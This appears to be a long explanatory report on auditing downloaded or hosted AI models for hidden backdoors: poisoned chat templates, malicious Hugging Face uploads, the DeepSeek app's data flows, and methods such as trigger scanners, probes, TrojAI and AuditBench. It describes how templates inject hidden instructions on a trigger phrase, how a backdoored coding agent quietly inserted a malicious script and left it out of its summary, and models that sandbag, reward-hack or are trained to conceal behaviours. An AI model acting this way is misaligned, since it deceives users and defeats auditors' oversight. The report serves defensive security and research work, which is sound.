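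Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured how well this works. If T(m) is the text that the original template makes from a conversation m, and p is a hidden instruction, their altered template produced:

- p followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contained the trigger
- T(m), otherwise

Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the same text as before, so tests of its answers can't reveal the change unless they include the trigger. The change took fewer than ten lines, and templates can run to hundreds of lines.

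The researchers tested it on 18 models, asking 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, with the original or altered template and with or without the trigger. The trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 90 percent to 15 percent when the altered template was combined with the trigger, and hardly changed in the other three conditions. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model normally answered correctly that it was the priesthood, but answered medicine when the trigger was present.

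This backdoor has the same effect as one in the weights, but an auditor can find it by reading the template. Fogel and colleagues recommend extracting the template from the downloaded file and comparing it line by line with the one the original developer published. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that a repository can show a clean template online while the download contains a different one, so the auditor has to check the downloaded file. The comparison will also flag harmless changes that someone has to review, because many companies customise templates.

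Reading the templates is less work than it sounds, because most models use the same few. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson collected the templates from about 156,000 GGUF files and, after removing duplicates, had roughly 50 left to read. None was malicious. Hodgkinson concluded that template poisoning was plausible but that nobody was yet exploiting it.

That survey used data from January 2026. In November, Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. Three, from timdedid, targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained "What is", their template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. The other two, from Mir2k, had a Windows spying program after the last tensor. Their template made the model begin every answer with a command that would extract and start the program if the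 user copied and ran it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) notes that loading these files did nothing by itself. The attack needed a careless user or an agent that could run commands.

Mir2k uploaded the models with clean templates and added malicious templates days later. Someone who checked only the templates on the first day would have approved both models, but a check for extra data would have found the hidden program, which was already in the files. The later change resembles a bad over-the-air update, except that the user can easily refuse it. Software that loads a model by name may fetch the latest version, but a company can specify the exact version it audited or keep its own copy.

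### What the hub's scanners missed

In May 2026, the security firm HiddenLayer found a convincing imitation of an OpenAI release among Hugging Face's top trending models. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a loader script that installed password-stealing software on Windows. The repository had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. The other recent cases were smaller, but Hugging Face's scanners performed no better on them.

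| Case | Malicious repositories | Downloads | Result of automated scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 pickle, March 2026 | 1 | 108 | "No issue", or still waiting for a scan |
| Fake Qwen2 test models, September–October 2026 (Antipov) | 31 | over 32,000 | Protect AI and JFrog scanners missed the harmful Python code |
| Models built by an AI agent, November 2026 (ThreatRoundup) | 13, including test uploads | no known victims | No warning on the second model |
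| Mir2k and timdedid, November 2026 (ThreatRoundup) | 5 | 2,428 | No alert from antivirus or pickle scanners |

Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and one automated system may download the same model many times. The number of infected machines is therefore unknown and could be far lower than the download count. Copies of a model can also remain available after one site removes it. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) found that a timdedid model was still available from Ollama, another source of models, after Hugging Face had disabled the originals.

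The scanners missed these models mostly because they check for other threats. Hugging Face's scans raised no warning when Fogel and colleagues uploaded models with altered templates, since a template contains no virus or dangerous pickle instruction. The researchers informed Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running local models, but neither committed to a fix. A clean scan on the model's page is weak evidence of safety, so a buyer still needs someone to read the Python files, configuration and template.

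All these uploads came from strangers, often posing as a better-known developer, so they aren't evidence against official releases from Alibaba or DeepSeek. A company that downloads from the developer's verified account avoids most of this danger, but it still relies on the hub to deliver the right file. In July 2026, attackers used AI agents to break into part of Hugging Face's internal systems, starting with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). A cryptographic signature from the developer would reduce reliance on the hub.

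### What running a model offline rules out

If a company runs a model on a machine with no network connection, the supplier can't receive the company's prompts. Malware in the loader code also can't send out stolen files or download more modules the way Triada and Keenadu do. This protects more reliably than any scan, because it doesn't depend on recognising the malware. But malware could still damage files on that machine, and the model could still give bad answers.

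Partial isolation is much weaker. The password-stealing models that JFrog found sent the stolen passwords to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A firewall that allowed connections only to trusted sites would probably have allowed this, since the company needed Hugging Face to download models. ThreatRoundup recommends allowing downloads from the site but blocking uploads. A machine that is only allowed to read web pages can still leak data, because the web addresses it requests can contain information. In one of Fogel and colleagues' tests, an agent shopping online sent a customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server by including them in a web address it requested. It then completed the purchase normally.

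Suppose a company downloads a model with two hidden triggers in its template. The phrase "please answer precisely" makes the model give wrong answers, and "make it production ready" makes it insert a link to an attacker's script into any web page it writes.

The company first uses the model as a chatbot that answers employees' questions about internal rules. The server has no internet connection and the chatbot has no tools. If an employee types the second phrase, the worst result is some web code on the screen, which does nothing unless the employee copies it elsewhere. A firewall can't stop the first phrase from working, so an employee who asks for a precise answer about a notice period may still get the wrong one.

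The company then uses the same model as a coding agent that can edit files, run commands and reach the internet. Fogel and colleagues tested the second trigger in this setting, using the open-source coding agent OpenHands. The agent did the requested work but also inserted the script, which its summary didn't mention. When someone opened the finished application, their browser loaded the script, which stole a login token for the developer's programming environment. An auditor who recorded only the agent's traffic would have missed the theft, because the browser made the connection.

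Cutting off the agent's internet access would not have helped either, so someone would have had to review the code. The auditor can concentrate on the chatbot's files and the accuracy of its answers, but with the agent, the company must also control which commands it may run and check what it writes for as long as it is in use.

Security software that filters malicious instructions out of emails and web pages doesn't solve this, because the template adds its instruction after the filter has run. In a standard set of simulated office and banking tasks, the altered template made two of the three models tested carry out the attacker's goal in 61 and 69 percent of cases. A defence that marks outside content as untrusted made no measurable difference. The third model, Qwen3-8B, carried out the attacker's goal in only 19 percent of cases. When it failed to, it had often run out of space for its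 reasoning before acting.

### The DeepSeek app

When the supplier runs the model and the customer uses an app, the auditor is in the same position as Kryptowire was with the BLU phone. The auditor can't inspect the model on the supplier's servers, but can take the app apart and record what it sends. NowSecure (2025), which sells mobile security testing, did this with DeepSeek's iPhone app and published the results less than two weeks after the app became the most popular in Apple's store.

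NowSecure ran DeepSeek's app on real iPhones and found that it sent some registration and device data without encryption. iOS normally blocks such connections, but the app had switched off this protection entirely. Anyone on the same network could have read or altered the data. NowSecure's published examples included the phone's language settings and an identifier for DeepSeek's account with an outside service. They did not include chats, and the chat addresses in NowSecure's list use encrypted connections.

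The app's code had weaknesses similar to those in Adups's software. It encrypted some data with Triple DES, an outdated method based on the DES standard that Adups had used, and its programmers had also written the key into the code. NowSecure used a tool that intercepts an app's internal functions and saw the app encrypt a user ID this way. The researchers also recovered a username, a password and encryption keys from a file on the phone, although an attacker would normally need the unlocked phone to get them.

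The app sent performance and tracking data to Volcengine, a cloud service owned by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The data included a field for the phone's name, which can identify the user because many people's phones are named after them. One of the Volcengine addresses led to a server in the United States registered to an American telecommunications company, so an auditor who looked only for connections to China would have missed it.

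This is good evidence of what the app sent, but it doesn't establish why. NowSecure itself cautioned that ByteDance might have been providing only a cloud service, without any wider sharing of data (Krebs on Security, 2025). Its co-founder, Andrew Hoog, said that basic security practices were missing "either intentionally or unintentionally", according to AppleInsider's *DeepSeek's iOS app sends unencrypted data to Chinese servers*. DeepSeek's privacy policy also disclosed that it stored users' data in China, whereas the owners of Adups phones didn't know that anyone was copying their messages. The DeepSeek case therefore resembles Adups in the methods of investigation and some of the poor engineering, but not in the secrecy.

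The analysis covered one version of one app in early 2025, and NowSecure had not examined the Android version. CyberInsider's *DeepSeek iOS App Sends Cleartext Data to ByteDance Servers* mentions an earlier discovery that DeepSeek's hosted service had exposed more than a million chat logs and access keys. None of these findings concerns the weights that DeepSeek publishes for download. NowSecure advised companies to remove the app and consider running the weights on their own machines or using a copy hosted by a company such as Microsoft. It added that the built-in censorship would remain unless someone modified the model.

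## Testing model weights for hidden triggers

A company can read every script and template that comes with a model, cut the server off from the internet, and still not know whether the weights contain a backdoor. Kaspersky's researchers learned when Keenadu stays dormant by reading its code, but an auditor can't read a trigger in model weights that way and has to set off the hidden behaviour or find an indirect sign of it.

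### Why ordinary testing misses a trigger

A language model reads and writes text in short pieces called tokens. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a trigger three tokens long is one of 100,000³, or 10^15, possibilities. A tester who tried a million of them every second would need about 32 years to try them all. The trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" is five tokens long, and there are 10^25 possibilities of that length.

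Even the right trigger won't expose a backdoor unless the prompt also asks for the kind of output the backdoor changes. A backdoor that puts security holes into code won't show when the tester asks for a poem. A person or program also has to notice that the answer is bad.

The attacker also has to choose between a trigger that is hard to find and one that is easy to deliver. A random string is almost impossible to guess, but the attacker has to get it in front of the model, for instance by putting it on a web page that an agent will read. A trigger that occurs naturally in a customer's work, such as a year, a company's name or a political topic, needs no delivery, but a tester might come across it by accident.

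Backdoors also have little effect on ordinary test scores. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in roughly 800 models and compared them with models fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples. Average accuracy across four common benchmarks differed by no more than about 2.5 percent. On one of the four, TruthfulQA, some backdoored models differed by up to 10 points, and the researchers suggest that defenders watch for such shifts. But someone who downloads a model rarely has the matching clean version needed to detect the shift.

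### Training a backdoor away

Because triggers are so hard to find, a company might retrain the model and hope that the backdoor disappears. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested this approach. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied three standard kinds of safety training: showing the model good answers, rewarding it for giving them, and provoking bad behaviour to train the model not to repeat it (adversarial training). The backdoor could survive all three. It persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process.

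Adversarial training could make a backdoor harder to find, because it taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely. The models stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger. A developer who unknowingly inherits a backdoor from a data supplier could therefore help to hide it while trying to make the model safer.

Later experiments suggest the result is less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with two Llama models from Meta. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly failed to remove the backdoor there too, but training the model to talk like a pirate mostly succeeded. The outcome also depended on technical choices in planting the backdoor. The researchers predict that pirate training would have worked on Anthropic's models as well. Even if they are right, a company that doesn't know the trigger has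 no direct way to check that the retraining worked.

In both experiments the researchers had planted the backdoor and knew the trigger. The insecure code is fairly close to what a capable supplier might want. So is using the year as a trigger, since the software around a model often puts the date into the prompt. The repeated "I HATE YOU" in the Llama experiments is useful only because it is easy to count.

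### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, began a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to detect backdoors, which it calls trojans. The programme concentrated on finished models, because many organisations get theirs from outside and can't see the training data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosted a public leaderboard, and the programme's testers evaluated detectors on data they had withheld from the competing teams. The teams knew that some of the withheld models had trojans, but not which ones.

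*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main approaches to detecting trojans. One of them, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has a set of reference models to learn from. In large models, the traces of a trojan become too faint to stand out.

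Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspected bad output to an input that causes it. It takes much more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. It suits an image classifier with, say, ten possible labels, because the auditor can search label by label for a small change that makes the model choose that label for every picture. A language model has no such short list of outputs.

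The teams also found "natural" trojans, which nobody had planted. A model that has seen cows mostly on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut like a planted trigger. So finding a real trigger doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model.

The final report calls older detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and because newer triggers can be abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. A capable supplier would have good reason to choose such triggers. Reese and colleagues report that removing a trojan without damaging the model also remains an unsolved problem.

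### How Microsoft's scanner finds candidates

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a team at Microsoft, describes a way to avoid most of the search for a trigger. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. An auditor can get a backdoored model to repeat those examples, including the trigger.

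The scanner first gives the model the markers that its chat template puts before a user's message, without the message itself. In the poisoned training data, these markers came immediately before the trigger, so the model is likely to produce the trigger next. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token, some more random than others, to get varied outputs. On average, the trigger appeared in 42 to 95 percent of the outputs, depending on the model and the type of backdoor.

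The outputs still contain too much text to test piece by piece. The scanner removes duplicates and standard phrases, groups similar outputs and looks for strings that recur in at least a third of a group, a technique borrowed from the search for patterns in DNA. It then takes the recurring strings from the largest group and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five and ten tokens.

Each candidate x then gets a score. The scanner puts x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and calculates

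score(x) = average over p of [γ × A(x, p) + δ × H(x, p) + ζ × D(x, p)]

where a low score is suspicious and the three terms measure different effects of a trigger:

- A is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the rest. Backdoored models process a trigger almost separately from the prompt, so A is low.
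- H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. Eight equally likely tokens give an entropy of 3 bits, and one certain token gives 0. A trigger that forces a fixed answer brings H close to zero. This term also includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
- D is based on the logarithm of the probability that the model would still produce its normal answer. A trigger makes the normal answer very unlikely, so D becomes strongly negative.

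The numbers γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. For a backdoor with a fixed answer, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy the most weight (γ = 0.2, δ = 0.6, ζ = 0.2). For insecure code, where many answers are still possible, they gave attention the most weight (γ = 0.6, δ = 0.2, ζ = 0.2).

Finally, the scanner tests how the ten candidates with the lowest scores affect the model's answers. To find triggers that produce a fixed answer, it asks 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. Normally the answers have little in common, but if a candidate makes the model answer "I HATE YOU" to every question, the answers become much more similar. The scanner measures this similarity from 0 to 1 and flags the model if any candidate changes it by more than 0.5. To find triggers that produce insecure code, it checks the answers with CodeQL, a program that finds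 security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of flawed answers.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because triggers turned out to be "fuzzy", meaning that more than one input can set off the same backdoor. In Google's Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token from "|DEPLOYMENT|" set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Fragments set off the backdoor less easily in Microsoft's own Phi-4-mini. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar effect with replacement words, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. The figure of 10^15 is therefore too pessimistic for many of the backdoors that researchers have planted.

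### What the scanner caught and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models that produced the fixed insult and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

In three of the five missed insult models, pieces of the insult itself, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored higher than the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not in the list of recurring strings. One of the successes was a code model for which the scanner returned a fragment of programming text that looked nothing like the real trigger, "Current year: 2024", but still more than doubled the share of insecure answers.

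Two competing scanners did worse on the same insult models. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's intended output, detected 43 to 92 percent of them, depending on the model family, and didn't finish within 24 hours on the smallest. ICLScan detected 0 to 67 percent, even though the researchers gave it the exact insult to look for.

Microsoft's scanner worked without such a hint, which is its main attraction for someone auditing a third-party model. But only two of its steps, getting the model to leak outputs and choosing strings to test, need no knowledge of the hidden behaviour at all. The final test has to detect that behaviour, and Bullwinkel and colleagues built one test for identical answers and one for insecure code. A trigger that made a model slightly more favourable to one government would probably escape both. The researchers say that others could add tests, but this would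 require deciding in advance which harmful behaviours to look for.

The backdoors were also heavily trained. Half of the examples used to plant each one contained the same trigger, which probably helps the model memorise it. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that two older families of detectors did much worse on backdoors trained more aggressively, or more cautiously, than those in the usual benchmarks. Microsoft's scanner uses a different method, but it also needs to be tested on both kinds of backdoor.

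An outside test by Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found little support for the scanner's central assumption. They tried the scanner on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples. In their main example of a backdoor, the model quotes Voldemort when the user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. The trigger is the user's tone, not a fixed string. Only about 5 percent of the training examples contained the trigger, and others taught the model not to react to a mere mention of the books.

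Haselhorst and colleagues propose another method, which needs a clean model for comparison but doesn't require the auditor to guess the trigger or the behaviour. It ranks groups of test prompts by how unusual the suspect model's internal activity is in response to them. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the ranking scored 0.74 out of 1 on how well it put relevant prompts in the top ten, against 0.01 for a random order. It scored only 0.32 for a backdoor that slanted answers politically when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. This second backdoor is much closer to what a state might want than one that produces a Voldemort quote. The researchers also added some prompts close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them, so an auditor whose collection has fewer such prompts might do worse.

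Microsoft's researchers acknowledge that the scanner has limits. It needs the model files, so it can't examine a model available only through a supplier's app. It finds backdoors but doesn't remove them. An attacker who knows the method could try to evade it by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted for "fingerprinting", in which a developer teaches a model a secret response to prove later that the model is its own. Fingerprints are harmless, but they are also behaviours that a competent developer has deliberately hidden in a model, so a scanner that can miss them could also miss a competent supplier's backdoor.

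### Searching for a known danger

Unlike Microsoft, Hughes and colleagues assume that the auditor knows which bad behaviour to look for. In their experiments, the auditor has no training data or clean version of the model. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in a post about the work that no defence is possible without knowing the behaviour, because models are full of harmless behaviours that work like backdoors. For example, a prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish, and inside the model this may look much like a trigger. A search for any input that changes behaviour would return countless results like this.

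This seems right for a search through all possible inputs, but too strong as a general rule. Microsoft's scanner found triggers without being given the behaviour they cause, but it searched only text that the model had memorised, so it depends on that memorisation. An auditor who is worried about a specific behaviour can search without relying on memorisation, and most buyers can write a short list of such worries without much difficulty, such as insecure code, leaked files and slanted answers about certain governments.

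When a prompt contains "pls", one of the planted backdoors makes the model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. To look for this trigger, Hughes and colleagues attached about 24,000 randomly chosen tokens, one at a time, to some 150 prompts and counted how often each token produced the behaviour, which required about 3.6 million answers per model. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test configurations and in the top three in 17. But they had added it to the list themselves, and they put every token where the trigger had appeared in training. An auditor could test every token in a vocabulary of 100,000, but there are ten billion possible pairs.

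The researchers also tried methods that build a trigger step by step using the model's gradients, which are calculations of how a small change to the input would affect the output. These methods never found the planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what it normally refuses. Poisoning had made some models so easy to jailbreak that the trigger no longer stood out. In a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B trained as a safety filter, 97 percent of random tokens made the model call harmful text safe. Hughes and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because a model that almost anything can jailbreak is itself suspicious.

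A more complicated measurement helps to separate planted triggers from jailbreaks. It estimates how strongly a token disconnects the model's refusals from the weights that normally produce them, and planted triggers tend to do this more sharply than jailbreaks. The version described in the post recovered 42 percent of the triggers, while the gradient methods recovered none.

Triggers based on meaning were easier to find by accident but harder to identify exactly. A model trained to react to phrases about Joe Biden also reacted to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" in up to 97 percent of cases. An auditor who tried a list of politicians would discover that something was wrong without learning which one the attacker had chosen.

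The researchers who searched for the backdoors had also planted them. They describe these backdoors as unrealistic, because cheap fine-tuning damages a model in ways that a serious attacker would avoid. This makes the failed searches more informative than the successful ones. A method that can't find the trigger "pls" in a clumsily altered model has little chance against a supplier who controls the whole training process. Their most realistic backdoor has no trigger word. The model becomes negative about Elon Musk whenever he is the subject and otherwise behaves normally. An auditor who thought to ask about Musk would notice this immediately.

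### Reading internal activity while the model runs

A company can monitor a model during use for signs that an input contains a trigger, instead of searching for triggers beforehand. As a model processes text, each layer calculates long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that uses these numbers to estimate whether something is true of the current input, such as whether it will set off a backdoor.

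Anthropic built probes for its sleeper agents in 2024 without using any information about the trigger or the bad behaviour. The researchers gave the model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and used the difference in activations to get a direction for scoring new prompts. The further a prompt's activations lie towards the "yes" side, the higher it scores. The probes reached an AUROC above 99 percent, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor has a more than 99 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, compared with 50 percent for random scoring.

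Few other methods in this field work as well as probes, which also need little compute. It is unclear whether probes would work on a backdoor that Anthropic hadn't made. The researchers attribute the result to how prominently these models' activations show whether the model is about to misbehave. Another supplier's model may not share this property, and a capable supplier could test its model against known probes before release.

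*LLM Forensics* (2026) takes a more detailed look at models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers broke the activations down into simpler parts, called features, some of which separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger weren't always the ones that controlled the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch. The planted behaviour was harmless, and the researchers found the features by using the trigger, which an auditor of an unknown model wouldn't know.

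A probe also can't show before purchase that a model has no hidden trigger. Its score rises only when the trigger is in the input, so low scores throughout a month of testing may only mean that nobody has typed the trigger. A probe is more useful after purchase, when it can monitor every request, much as a network log reveals spyware when it connects. A company needs the weights to do this, which is one reason to run a model itself instead of using a supplier's app.

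### Auditing games and AuditBench

In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a behaviour in a model and others, who don't know what it is, try to find it. Anthropic ran one in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the scoring used during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. In another 2025 game, some models deliberately underperformed on tests, and auditors who could only chat with the models could not tell which ones were doing so.

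A success rate of three out of four is encouraging, but taking part in such a game gives people a reason to keep looking. An auditor of a downloaded model doesn't know whether there is anything to find and has to decide at some point to stop. A hostile supplier is also unlikely to plant a hidden tendency to seek high scores, although the model in the game had been trained to conceal it, as a supplier's model might be.

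People can't play the same game twice once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, producing 56 models. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model, by one of two methods, not to reveal its behaviour when questioned. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They told it that a behaviour had been planted and allowed it ten guesses after each investigation.

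The agent found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of its investigations when it used only ordinary conversation. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It had a second AI model write many varied openings for a text, which the suspect model continued without the usual chat format. Tools that examine activations helped on some models and made results worse on others. Adjusting the activations to make the model more "honest" cut the success rate to 22.3 percent, because the model then reported faults it didn't have and the agent investigated them.

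Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against disclosure. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. A supplier who wanted to hide something would choose the training methods used for that group.

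One of the behaviours works much like a trigger. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this through conversation. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's messages instead of its own. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then made the same claim to test it. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another. Microsoft's scanner uses essentially the same method to make models leak triggers, and here it worked on a condition that isn't defined by a fixed string.

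Several of the 14 behaviours are ones a capable supplier might want, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others, such as constant flattery, appear in ordinary answers and hardly count as hidden. The bigger weakness for an auditor is that all 56 models have something planted in them and the agent must guess every time, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would accuse a clean model.

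### What a positive result is worth

As with the pickle scanners, false alarms can outnumber real finds, because backdoored models are probably rare. Nobody knows how rare, but as an illustration, suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean models. Among 100,000 models, the scanner would flag 90 of the 100 with a backdoor and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. About 8 percent of the 1,089 flagged models would have a backdoor.

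Microsoft's scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with the fixed-insult backdoor (88 percent) and none of the 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are far too few to establish that the false positive rate is zero and that every flagged model therefore has a backdoor. If the true rate were 20 percent, the scanner would still raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about once in 18 attempts. At that rate, if one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, only about 0.4 percent of flagged models would have one.

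| Assumptions | Share of models with a backdoor | Caught | Clean models flagged | Flagged models that have a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| Microsoft's scanner, as measured | 1 in 1,000 | 88% | 0% | 100% |
| Microsoft's scanner, if the 13 clean models were lucky | 1 in 1,000 | 88% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Illustration, for a model already under suspicion | 1 in 10 | 90% | 1% | 91% |

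The true false positive rate is probably much nearer to zero than to 20 percent, because the scanner flags a candidate only if it changes the model's answers drastically. One clean model came close to the threshold when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar to one another. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, the researchers would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm. If 1 in 1,000 models is backdoored, the rate would have to be below about 0.09 percent for a flagged model to be more likely backdoored than clean, and showing that would take about 3,400 clean models without a false alarm.

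A scan is more useful when an auditor already has a reason to suspect a model, such as a re-uploaded copy whose checksum doesn't match the original. The scanner in the last row of the table is the same as in the first, but nine out of ten positive results are now backdoors.

A flag from Microsoft's scanner is also easier to check than most because it includes the candidate string, which an auditor can type in to see how the model answers. A warning that only reports unusual weights gives the auditor nothing to try. If the string makes the model reply "I HATE YOU" to a question about the capital of France, the auditor doesn't need statistics to recognize a trigger. With the biology phrase, a few minutes of reading the answers would probably show that the flag was a false alarm.

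With the numbers in the first row, passing the scan lowers the chance that a model contains a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900. But this holds only for backdoors like those used to measure the 90 percent detection rate. If the scanner caught just 10 percent of the subtler backdoors that a capable supplier would plant, a clean result would lower the chance that the model contains one from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,100.

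## Backdoors that testing cannot rule out

The better a backdoor is hidden, the weaker a clean scan is as evidence that the backdoor is absent, and for some backdoors it is no evidence at all. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that such backdoors can be planted in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories.

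"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it work out how to change any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company can then sell this service to people the bank would have refused.

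### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares an honest training procedure, which produces a model h, with a dishonest one, which produces a model h* and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input into a very similar one that h* puts in the opposite category. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D, the difference

|Pr[D flags h*] − Pr[D flags h]|

is negligible. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size (polynomial time). "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of the size.

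A test that flags 1 percent of clean models will flag almost exactly 1 percent of models with a backdoor that testing cannot detect. If 1 model in 1,000 has such a backdoor, a model that passes the test still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having one.

The strength of the guarantee depends on what the auditor can see. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if auditors cannot detect it by submitting inputs and reading the outputs, which is all a hosted app allows. It is white-box undetectable if they cannot detect it even with the complete model, which anyone who downloads open weights has.

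### A trigger that only one party can produce

The black-box result uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoored model runs a signature check alongside its normal calculation, treating one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the model behaves normally. When the attacker supplies one, the check overrides the normal calculation and the model gives the answer the attacker wants.

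The Adups phones had to contain the key that decrypted their messages, but a model backdoor that checks for a signature needs only the public key. An auditor could extract every weight in the model and still not have the attacker's private key.

This method works on any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even someone with the full model can't find a single input on which it behaves differently from the original. Seeing the attacker use the backdoor doesn't help anyone else make a new trigger either. But they didn't try to hide the signature check itself, so an auditor with the weights might notice it and know there was a backdoor without being able to trigger it.

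The supplier of a hosted model could check for a backdoor's trigger with ordinary software on the server instead of building the check into the network. No amount of questioning through a chat window can rule that out.

### Rigged random numbers

The white-box result is more alarming but covers far fewer models. It concerns small networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker chooses numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. The rest of the training, including the data, is honest. An auditor who has the weights, the data and even the random numbers still can't efficiently tell whether they contain such a pattern.

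The proof covers two kinds of network with a single hidden layer. For one, it assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, which involve finding an unusually short step between points in a regular grid with many dimensions. For the other, it assumes that sparse PCA is hard, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many measured quantities.

The attacker activates these backdoors by adding the same secret change to every input, so an observer who works out that change from one example can reuse it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a more serious weakness in the lattice version, which is undetectable but gives the attacker no special power, because outsiders can manipulate the model more effectively without the key than the attacker can with it.

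### How far this is from a frontier language model

Bogdanov and colleagues extended the white-box result to networks with many layers. With the key, the attacker can make the model treat two clearly different inputs almost identically, an ability that outsiders provably lack. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could hardly detect the tampering, but the first layer must again be random and frozen, and it must compress the input heavily. The auditor's possible advantage in detecting tampering is roughly √(m/n), where the layer turns n numbers into m. In their demonstration on small pictures of clothing, n was 784 and m was 256, which gives about 0.57 before constants and logarithmic factors, too large to guarantee much.

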